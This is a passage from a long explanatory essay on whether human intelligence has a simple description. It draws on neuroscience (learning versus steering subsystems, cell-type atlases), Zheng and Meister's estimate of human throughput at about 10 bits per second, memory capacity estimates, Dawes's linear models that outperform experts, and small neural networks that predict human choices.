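Humans could have an ordinary number of neurons and still differ in a small but important way in how those neurons connect. In slides for a talk, *Critique of Pure Learning*, Zador notes that the gorilla Koko learned about 1,000 signs but no syntax, and that human brains have language areas in standard places. He thinks this suggests that humans can learn language because of an innate aptitude. If he is right, evolution added something besides neurons, though it may still have a short description.

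### Learning and steering

Byrnes gives a precise version of the general hypothesis, last revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if its output is at first no more useful to the animal than chance, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network that starts with random weights learns from scratch in this sense, and so does an empty memory stick.

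He estimates that over 90% of the human brain by volume belongs to this group, which he calls the learning subsystem. The cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath it, make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum at the back adds about 10%. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, works from birth, and he calls it the steering subsystem. He first estimated 96%, but later decided that the thalamus and the pallidum, both deep structures, didn't clearly belong in the learning subsystem.

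According to a companion essay, *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026), the learning subsystem finds patterns in sensory input and builds knowledge and skills, while the steering subsystem runs innate reactions, such as goosebumps in the cold. For instance, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, often a bird of prey. This circuit connects directly to another for running away.

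The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem by sending it reward and error signals. In Byrnes's simplified example, a person's brainstem rewards the cortex for gaining social status, while a squirrel's brainstem rewards its cortex for burying nuts. Similar learning algorithms then learn very different skills.

This division would explain why the brain processes vision twice, once in the cortex and once in the superior colliculus. If the cortex learns from scratch, nothing determines in advance which of its neurons will represent an expanding dark shape. The genome therefore can't connect those neurons to the escape circuit, so the escape reflex needs its own detector in the superior colliculus.

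The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is separate from the claim that it is uniform. Byrnes says that 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still fit his definition of learning from scratch. He doesn't believe the cortex works this way, but the possibility means that a cortex that starts out useless could still have a design that takes a very long description.

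### What would refute the division

Byrnes's hypothesis implies that any useful behaviour a newborn has not learned must come from the brainstem or hypothalamus. He allows for minor exceptions, but clear cases of the cortex directing such behaviour would count heavily against the hypothesis. The evidence on movement so far seems to support it. He cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.

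Good tests are hard to devise. Respected books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, but other researchers found that babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. A behaviour that appears at three months may have been learned, since by then the infant has been awake for about four million seconds. It is also hard to tell which part of a baby's brain produces a given movement.

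Learning can also begin before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity pass across the retina before the eyes work, and Byrnes suggests that they could serve as practice data for the cortex. This would explain why animals that had never seen had neurons tuned to angle. It also makes his hypothesis harder to refute, because he can attribute almost any early structure to learning in the womb. A decisive experiment would have to block the waves as well as the light. If useful circuits still formed, the genome must have specified them. Sharma and colleagues mention a similar result, in which bands of visual cortex that respond mainly to one eye can develop even without early signals from the retina. This shows that innate processes can lay out part of the cortex in some detail, although the bands are not useful behaviour.

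The commenter also asked, more generally, why evolution wouldn't give the cortex a head start on edges, which have been part of the visual world for as long as there have been eyes. Byrnes replied that in several places the brain appears to mix incoming signals at random before it learns from them. In the cerebellum, about 50 billion tiny neurons do this, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. In fruit flies, a similar structure is wired differently even in genetically identical animals. Evolution can't preset the stage that learns from a random mixture, because that stage has no fixed input.

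The commenter accepted this for the cerebellum and for flies but doubted that the cortex has such random mixing, citing evidence that connections between its layers are quite specific. The argument is therefore weakest for the part of the brain that matters most for thought. But the commenter eventually agreed that a program that learned from scratch could reach much the same state as a brain, perhaps more slowly, and that what evolution had put into the cortex was probably not strictly necessary. For machines, this agreement matters more than the dispute over how the cortex is wired.

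### The case for many mechanisms

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that natural selection solves particular problems as they arise and does not favour simple, general designs. They therefore expect the mind to be "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", with separate programs for recognising faces, finding food, choosing mates and watching for predators.

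A good deal of evidence supports specialised mechanisms. Nielsen lists behaviours that researchers have found in every culture, including music, dance, swear words, pronouns and a taboo on incest between mother and son. Particular brain areas control many behaviours, and these areas are in similar places in all people. Zador's slides describe a rescued beaver that built dams without having learned how from its parents. Minsky drew on evidence of this kind for his society of mind, in which intelligence gets its power from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

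Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, turned the same view into advice for engineers. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and compared its parts to organs. Removing a person's heart stops the whole system rather than making it less efficient, and he thought that the mind's parts depend on one another in the same way.

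He also argued that such a system must have nearly the same design in everyone. If an eye needed five independent genes, each present in only a fifth of the population, one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. The small differences between clever and less clever people therefore reveal little about how intelligence works. An AI researcher mostly has to explain the machinery that all humans share and an amoeba lacks.

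Yudkowsky blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain all of intelligence. He granted that neural networks could be trained on many kinds of problem, but denied that this made them generally intelligent. His view has held up poorly as a forecast about engineering, since language models are neural networks and now reason about most subjects, but it could still be true of the brain.

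However, a general learning algorithm could also explain the evidence from brain areas. Fibres from the eyes reach the same part of the cortex in everyone, so such an algorithm would produce a visual area there in everyone. Yudkowsky himself cited research suggesting that the face area, a standard example of an innate module, also handles other kinds of fine visual expertise. And people in every culture may have pronouns because everyone needs a quick way to refer to themselves and others.

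None of this explains the beaver, but Byrnes's theory is compatible with it. In his example, a bird might have an innate sense of what a good song sounds like but no innate knowledge of how to sing one, and learn to sing by trial and error. A beaver could similarly have innate preferences about running water and learn the movements that satisfy them. The two camps are closer than they seem, since both accept that animals inherit knowledge and disagree about which parts of the brain hold it and in what form.

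### Where the variety is

Counts of cell types help show where the brain's inherited machinery is. In 2004 the neuroscientist Richard Masland estimated that the cortex alone might contain as many as 1,000 cell types, which would have supported Minsky's case for many specialised mechanisms. Since then researchers have sorted millions of mouse brain cells by which genes are active in them. The resulting atlases contain thousands of types, but Chen and Macosko report that the greatest variety is in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and other deep regions. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum consist largely of the same types repeated, with modest local differences.

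Chen and Macosko attribute this to what the regions do. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in a precise order, coordinated with breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. It is one of hundreds of innate behaviours, each with its own inputs, outputs and timing, and each may need its own kinds of cell. A learning algorithm that works on any content, by contrast, can run on many copies of the same few kinds of cell.

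So the diversity that Minsky described exists, but much of it is in the parts of the brain that keep the body going and set its goals. This evidence comes from mice, however, and neurons of one type can form circuits that do different things, so we can't infer the number of algorithms from the number of types. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing, so their agreement with him is not independent support. But the atlases, most of them from 2023, don't rely on his theory.

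A uniform cortex may still depend on elaborate guidance from these deep regions. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, presents its writer's argument, first made in 2016, that evolution probably built many specific cost functions (measures of error or success that training tries to improve) and that different ones train different parts of the cortex. If so, much of the brain's design would serve to guide the cortex's learning.

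Byrnes thinks that general intelligence needs only some of this guidance, including curiosity and probably a built-in tendency to attend to things like human faces and speech. Without these, he suggests, a learner might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people and technology. He doesn't think it needs hunger, fear of spiders or even guilt, partly because he has known people who seemed to lack the usual social feelings and still understood the world well.

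This bears on the premise that one general way of learning accounts for most of what the brain does, with little help from special-purpose mechanisms. There is fairly good evidence that a few learning algorithms account for most of it, but it is doubtful that they need little help, at least in infants. A machine, however, can get help from other sources. A language model trains on text, and people have already selected much of what is worth learning by writing about what interests them.

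### How much biological detail matters

Even if the cortex repeats a single circuit, the parts of that circuit may be complicated. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured the complexity of one neuron by training artificial networks to imitate it. They used a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, including its branching input fibres, and the networks learned to predict its output, millisecond by millisecond, from the signals arriving at its connections. Accurate predictions required networks with five to eight layers. When the researchers removed one kind of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

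This is a strong argument against equating one neuron with one unit of an artificial network, since doing so underestimates the brain's computing power. We can infer much less from the result about how long a description of the brain's design must be, because billions of cortical neurons follow the same few plans and each plan needs to be described only once.

It also leaves open how much of the neuron's behaviour contributes to thought. Predicting the exact voltages in a transistor takes elaborate physics, yet a computer uses it only as a switch. If the branching fibres perform useful calculations, a machine may need more units to match them. It would not need a new kind of unit, since ordinary ones in several layers reproduced the neuron's output.

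Some biological details look like workarounds for the limits of living cells. Training an artificial neural network passes information about errors backwards through many layers of weights, which neurons can't easily do. Byrnes suggests that random mixing gives the brain some of the benefit of an extra trainable layer, which an engineer can simply add. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, yet according to Byrnes people can live independently and hold a job without one.

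Yudkowsky worried about the opposite mistake, that people who simplify the brain's design may throw out something essential because they don't understand what it does. He thought early AI researchers had done this when they assumed intelligence needs nothing like sight or hearing. Language models have since made that example less convincing, because early ones could converse, translate and answer questions on many subjects after training on text alone.

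## How many bits per second human thinking handles

The argument's third premise is that human performance is modest when measured. One way to measure it is to count the information a person handles per second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of experiments, games and world records. They concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion.

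### Counting the bits in an action

Throughput, as Zheng and Meister define it, includes only differences that matter to a task. A typist who presses a key slightly harder than usual produces the same text, so the extra force adds nothing. In symbols:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context C, which includes the task and everything the person has done so far. If someone copies a page without mistakes, an observer who has the page can predict every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and the throughput equals H(A).

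An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. With 5 characters to a word and 1 bit to a character, that gives:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The result depends heavily on the last factor. At ten keystrokes per second, a keyboard with 32 equally likely keys would allow 5 bits per keystroke, or 50 bits per second. Each keystroke in English carries less information because a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters. Most people also type much more slowly than experts. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

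Zheng and Meister give these figures for other tasks:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when one of several lights flashes | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's Cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to spoken English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards (2018 record) | 17.7 |
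| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising an object | 30–50 |

The figure for speech still includes much of the redundancy that the typing estimate removes. At 160 words a minute, a comfortable pace for an audience, the typing method gives only 13 bits per second. For reading, Zheng and Meister assume that the eye pauses for 200 to 250 milliseconds at a time and takes in seven to nine letters per pause. But *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is 20 bits per second at 1 bit per character. The figure for recognising objects covers only half a second, or 15 to 25 bits per glance, so it doesn't show whether people could keep up that rate for minutes. The "10" is therefore a round number for results between about 5 and 50.

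Slow fingers don't explain why the rate is so low. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's Cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second before making a move.

The rate may not be constant, however. Experiments in the 1950s suggested that it was, because people's reaction times grew in proportion to the number of bits in the choice. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, note that those experiments used simple choices between separate options. When people had to track something continuously, their measured rate rose with the difficulty of the task. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual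 Decision Making Task*, measured a narrower ability, selecting which information to process, and found a limit of 3 to 4 bits per second.

### How much the senses deliver

The figure of a billion bits per second comes from the eye. Each cone cell, which detects colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. The retina then compresses the signal. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each firing 50 pulses a second at 2 bits per pulse, so it carries at most 100 million bits per second.

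Other estimates are lower. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million bits per second for the human retina, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. *The restless brain*, a 2015 review, puts the rate at 1 million bits per second leaving the retina and 10,000 reaching the main input layer of the visual cortex. Estimates of the input therefore range from a thousand to a hundred million times the output, depending on where researchers measure it and whose figures they use.

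Zheng and Meister call the factor of 100 million possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science, but it compares the eye's capacity with the information used in a task. The figure for the eye includes every change in brightness that a cone could signal, while the figure for behaviour includes only what matters to the task. If we count only what matters to the task, the typist's page also holds just 1 bit per character, and an accurate typist loses none of it. Much of the ratio therefore reflects visual information that a person can safely ignore.

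### A lifetime at 10 bits per second

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and lives for 80 years has about 1.7 billion waking seconds:

80 × 365 × 16 × 3,600 s ≈ 1.7 × 10⁹ s

1.7 × 10⁹ s × 10 bits/s = 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 2 gigabytes

This would fit on a cheap memory stick, and it is a generous figure, since nobody works at an expert typist's pace all day.

People remember even less. In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, treated memory as a communication channel from the past to the future. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory could improve a score. To allow for guessing, he often compared the scores with those of people who had not seen or heard the material.

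*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) reports that people retained about 2 bits for each second of study, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that comes to a little over a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. The estimate is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, note that another researcher published a detailed critique of Landauer's work and that Landauer replied. Their estimate for language is also small. They assume that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms and that picking out each one's meaning from the possible meanings takes about 300 bits. Adding the language's sounds, the sequence of sounds in each word, and word frequencies brings the total to about 12.5 million bits, of which grammar accounts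 for only about 700. A child who learns all this in 18 years acquires about 1,900 bits a day, which is about three minutes' worth at 10 bits per second.

A list of the brain's wiring would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome can supply at most 6 billion of them, and if the limit of 10 bits per second applies to everything the brain learns, a lifetime adds only another 17 billion. The remaining detail would then have to be regular, redundant or random, and a machine wouldn't need to copy it. Zheng and Meister similarly conclude that the brain's connections could store about 10,000 times as much as a person ever needs to.

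This conclusion would be wrong if people learned a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister doubt that they do, and cite an experiment in which other researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

But the stripes changed only one simple statistic of what the kittens saw. People also learn to recognise hundreds of faces, voices and materials, and they can't put most of that knowledge into words. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes of raw input through the eyes by the age of four, fifty times as much as the text in the largest training sets. Much of this is repetition, since a scene changes little from one moment to the next,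 but nobody knows how much of the rest the brain keeps. Two gigabytes is a reasonable limit on what a person can deliberately study, though not on everything a brain has learned.

### The few items in working memory

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is even smaller. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, the psychologist George Miller put its limit at seven items, give or take two.

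An item can hold a lot of information, though. Chess masters remember a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, so the same number of items covers more of the board than it does for beginners, who don't know these groups. *One Minute Every Moment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the more extreme example of Andrea Muzii, who memorised a 630-digit number, or about 2,000 bits, in five minutes. If he held it as seven items, each contained nearly 300 bits.

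This probably overstates what working memory can hold at once. Memory athletes typically imagine walking through a familiar place and leaving what they want to remember along the route, which draws on long-term memory. Muzii's rate over the five minutes was also an ordinary 7 bits per second. People get around the limit on items by spending years learning items that each hold more information.

### The objection from movement

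Neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied to Zheng and Meister in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). According to Xie and Alanwar, they object that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They think this control involves most neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei had told The New York Times that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the case for a low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

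How much higher the rate would be depends on what is counted. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the subject, roughly calculates that it takes about 465 bits per second to describe the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with 10 possible positions for each group. That figure is too high by Zheng and Meister's rules, because the position of a knee now largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later. But the calculation also leaves out detail, since ten positions per group describe a gymnast's movements very coarsely.

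*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains how both sides can be right. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube makes one choice about which face to turn, and their fingers, spinal cord and sense of touch then carry it out through many fine adjustments. Zheng and Meister count only the choice, not the adjustments.

The objection therefore narrows the claim from the whole brain to deliberate thought, speech and choice. The bit rate of these activities is still relevant to writing a contract or proving a theorem, but not to physical work such as nursing or plumbing, and it gives no reason to expect that work to be easy to automate.

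Even for deliberate thought, the measurements depend on what people eventually do or recall. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink aims to build a fast link between brain and computer because communicating through one's fingers is "too slow". Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would use such a link at only about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would be fast enough. Jiang leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans and ideas.

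### Slow but not necessarily simple

These measurements are good evidence that people think slowly and narrowly. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and a guest at a noisy party can follow only one conversation. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't have 1,000 thoughts in parallel.

Machines don't share this limit and can take in far more material. At 10 bits per second and 5 bits a word, a person would need about 300 lifetimes to take in a trillion words, and the largest language models train on many trillions. So machines have plenty of room to exceed people in speed and breadth, whatever the brain's design turns out to be.

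But a low rate doesn't mean that the computation behind each bit is simple. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole proved that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The smaller factor takes only 28 bits to write down, about three seconds' worth of throughput, but finding the factors reportedly took Cole three years of Sundays.

Throughput doesn't measure the quality of thinking either. A typical chess position offers around 30 legal moves, so a move carries about 5 bits whether a grandmaster or a beginner chooses it. Merkle inferred from Landauer's small estimate of the information in human memory that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than people had in 1988, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". Knowing how much information memory holds isn't enough to work out how to organise the hardware.

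The number of neurons is another reason for caution. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decisions. A fruit fly flies, mates and finds food with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions, has about a billion. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister suggests that the complicated part may be choosing which 10 bits to use. A driver, for instance, keeps switching between the mirrors and the speedometer, which require different information.

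Researchers have barely tested this idea. If it is right, much of the difficulty of thinking lies in selecting what to think about, and counting the resulting bits does not measure that difficulty. To find out whether people's choices follow short rules, psychologists have to compare those choices with the predictions of simple formulas.

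## Simple models that predict or outperform human judgement

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, thought that simple rules lie behind much of what people do. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he illustrated this with an ant making its way home across a beach. The ant climbs a dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and keeps changing direction, so its path looks irregular and would be hard to describe. But the complexity of the path comes from the beach, and a small machine with a few rules might leave much the same track. It would only need to head for home, climb steep slopes at an angle and go round anything it couldn't cross.

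Simon then made the same claim about people. A man, he wrote, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and most of the apparent complexity of his behaviour reflects the complexity of his surroundings. Simon limited the argument to thinking and left out the rest of the body, although he believed it held for the whole person. He also qualified it by counting most of what people remember as part of the environment they adapt to.

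Under the second qualification, everything a doctor has learned about disease counts as part of the environment, the beach in Simon's analogy, and only the machinery that uses this knowledge has to be simple. His claim is therefore closer to saying that the brain's design has a short description than that human performance does.

He presented this as a hypothesis that researchers could test by checking whether simple rules reproduce what people do. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, called it a clear case of scientists deliberately distorting reality and then accepting the distortion as a "complete and exhaustive" account (Weizenbaum, 1975). His complaint is a fair warning about any model of behaviour, because a model can match what researchers chose to record and miss the rest.

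### Formulas against experts

Psychologists had already begun to compare experts with very simple formulas. A linear model takes several pieces of information, called cues, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with statistical methods at predicting outcomes such as patients' responses to treatment. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that the statistical methods did as well as or better than the clinicians in every study.

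Later researchers fitted a linear model to an expert's own predictions, choosing weights that reproduced that expert's judgements as closely as possible. The model usually predicted the real outcomes better than the expert did. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, at first thought this was because experts follow sound principles but get tired, bored or distracted, while the model applies the same principles consistently.

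Then he asked an assistant to try weights of random size but with the right sign, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour. The assistant built 10,000 such models for each set of data. On average they did about as well as the models of the experts, so the experts' particular weights had contributed little.

Dawes published the full comparison in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The figures are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

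| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (80 judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades (41 judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
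| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies. In three, they also beat weights that researchers fitted to some of the cases and tested on others. Fitted weights are unreliable when data are scarce, and Dawes estimated that they need 15 to 20 cases per cue before they do better than equal ones. Some figures in the table are less reliable than others. The 0.19 for faculty ratings, for example, comes from an admissions committee whose scores were usable for only 23 of 111 students.

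### An example with three cues

The committee had three cues, which were an entrance exam score, a grade average and a rating of how selective the applicant's college was. Suppose Ann has an exam score of 750, a grade average of 3.3 and a college rated 3, while Ben has 680, 3.7 and a college rated 4. Nobody can sensibly add 750 to 3.3, so the first step is to put the cues on a common scale. For each cue, subtract the average of all applicants and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the applicants are spread. If the averages are 650, 3.5 and 3, and the standard deviations are 50, 0.2 and 1, the sums are:

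Ann: (750 − 650)/50 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.2 + (3 − 3)/1 = 2.0 − 1.0 + 0 = 1.0

Ben: (680 − 650)/50 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.2 + (4 − 3)/1 = 0.6 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.6

Ben scores higher. He still leads, 3.2 to 3.0, if the exam counts double. Ann overtakes him only when the exam counts more than about 2.1 times as much as each of the other cues.

Many comparisons are like this, which is why random weights do so well. Dawes gives a more general example, in which one person computes X + 2Y from two unrelated cues and another computes 2X + Y. Each gives double weight to the cue that the other thinks less important, but their results still have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum" because accuracy barely falls as the weights move away from the best ones.

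A good fit reveals little about the rule behind the data. Experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size, shape and greyness, using the formula ij + jk + ik, which adds the products of each pair of features. A model that simply added the three features used the wrong formula, yet its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with those values.

### Consistency

In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) separated two reasons why experts might do worse than a formula: they may weight the evidence poorly, or they may weight it inconsistently from one case to the next. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, tests and group exercises, rated each on seven qualities such as leadership and motivation, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel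 compared the overall ratings with supervisors' later opinions of the candidates' work.

They also simulated two kinds of random judge, each 10,000 times. One drew seven random weights and applied them to every candidate, while the other drew new weights for each candidate.

| Method | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
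| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One random set for all candidates | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Optimal weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company B the experts did about as well, on average, as random weights that changed for each candidate. A single random set of weights, applied to every candidate, beat the experts in every simulation there and in 77% of simulations at Company A. Still, the experts weren't judging at random. Yu and Kuncel report that they beat the changing weights in most simulations at Company B too, although for the first sample this is hard to reconcile with the similar averages.

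Psychologists describe the effect of inconsistency with an equation called the lens model. Apart from a term for knowledge that the formula can't capture, it comes to:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

G is how closely the judge's weights match the best weights, Rₑ is how well the cues can predict the outcome, and Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies the weights. For example, if Rₑ is 0.4 and G is 0.9, a perfectly consistent judge (Rₛ = 1) scores 0.36. A judge with an Rₛ of 0.5 scores 0.18, which is near the experts' actual scores.

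So these studies found a simple way to do the task well, but people follow it only roughly. A formula that beats a judge isn't a short description of that judge, because someone who weighs the same cues differently from one case to the next takes more bits to describe than someone who always adds them up the same way.

### What the formulas leave to people

Every formula in these studies depends on people who decided what to measure. Yu and Kuncel's formulas combined seven ratings that trained psychologists had made from watching and talking to the candidates. Writing about expertise in general, Dawes argued that people are good at choosing the right cues and judging whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them.

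In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded several features of each sample and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival, but only the doctors could read the samples to supply those features.

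The outcomes were also hard to predict by any method. In the studies of real patients, students and employees, even predictions made with optimal weights never had a correlation above 0.69 with the outcomes, which means they explained less than half of the variation. At Company A, the best formula explained about 6%. If outcomes depend mostly on luck or on things that no cue records, even a brilliant judge can do little better than simply adding up the cues. Experts' low scores therefore partly reflect how unpredictable careers are, not just how well the experts judge.

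A formula can also fail when a rare fact overrides everything else. Psychologists call this a "broken-leg" cue, after Meehl's example of someone who goes to the cinema every week but won't go with a broken leg, which a human judge can notice. Yu and Kuncel reply that such facts are rare and that people think they see them more often than they do, so their mistaken exceptions lower accuracy more than their correct ones raise it. This is a good argument for using formulas in hiring, where average accuracy over many cases matters most, but a weaker one in fields where one unusual case matters more than a hundred ordinary ones.

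### How much memory a choice needs

Other researchers have tried to predict what people and animals will choose next, whether or not the choice is a good one. A typical experiment offers several options that pay different rewards, and the rewards change without warning. The classical model keeps a single value for each option and updates it after every reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

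If someone expects 50 points from an option and gets 70, and α is 0.3, the option's new value is 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 56. The person is then more likely to choose options with higher values.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, tested how little memory a model needs to predict choices in six kinds of reward-learning task, three with animals and three with people. Their tiny networks carried one to four numbers from each choice to the next, though they also tested larger networks. In all six kinds of task, the tiny networks predicted choices better than classical models that tracked the same number of quantities.

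Networks with one to four units were enough to fit the choices of monkeys, rats and mice, and adding more units didn't help. Networks with 5 to 20 units fitted people's choices best, although those with two to four still beat the classical models of the same size.

The networks had very little memory, but even a network of one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, compared with 2 to 10 parameters in a classical model. The tasks were also very simple, and Ji-An and colleagues say that animals choosing between two options could be expected to need to track few quantities.

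In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues had 862 people choose among four options whose rewards drifted over 150 rounds. Random guessing would predict 25% of their choices. The best classical equation, chosen from many versions, predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to. A flexible neural network predicted 68.3%.

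To find out what the equation lacked, the researchers replaced its parts with small neural networks one step at a time. Allowing any rule for updating an option's value, instead of the fixed one, raised the score only to 60.8%. Letting the values of the other options affect the update raised it to 65.4%. When they instead gave the model a separate memory of past rewards and choices, it reached 68.3%, the same as the unrestricted network. The equation's arithmetic was nearly right, but it stored too little about the past by keeping only one running value per option. The successful model tracked both the last few rewards and rewards over the long run.

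People were more likely to choose an option again if it had paid 40 points and then 60 than if it had paid 80 and then 60, as though they expected the rise to continue. A running average predicts the opposite, because 80 and 60 have the higher average.

The two studies are compatible because they use different standards of simplicity. Ji-An and colleagues counted how many numbers a model must carry forward, and found that a handful was enough for animals. Eckstein and colleagues compared people with an equation that remembers little besides a running value for each option. A few numbers with flexible update rules can hold much more about the past than that equation does. Both studies found that the classical equations are too simple and that people need more memory than those equations allow, though the models in both were still smaller than a brain.

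Richer memory also made people's choices more orderly. People often repeated one option many times or tried all four in turn. A standard compression program could therefore shorten their choice sequences more than those of a model that had only the running values, even though the mechanism behind people's choices was more complicated.

### One model for many experiments

Each of these models covers one task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many with a single model. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained a language model on them. Their model, Centaur, consists of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion weights, and new weights equal to 0.15% of that number.

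The researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices they had kept out of its training. It predicted those choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. On average, it gave about 64% probability to what a person actually did, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These are geometric averages calculated from the published scores. Centaur also still predicted choices well when the researchers changed a story about spaceships to one about magic carpets, and it predicted people's answers better than plain Llama in logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of its training.

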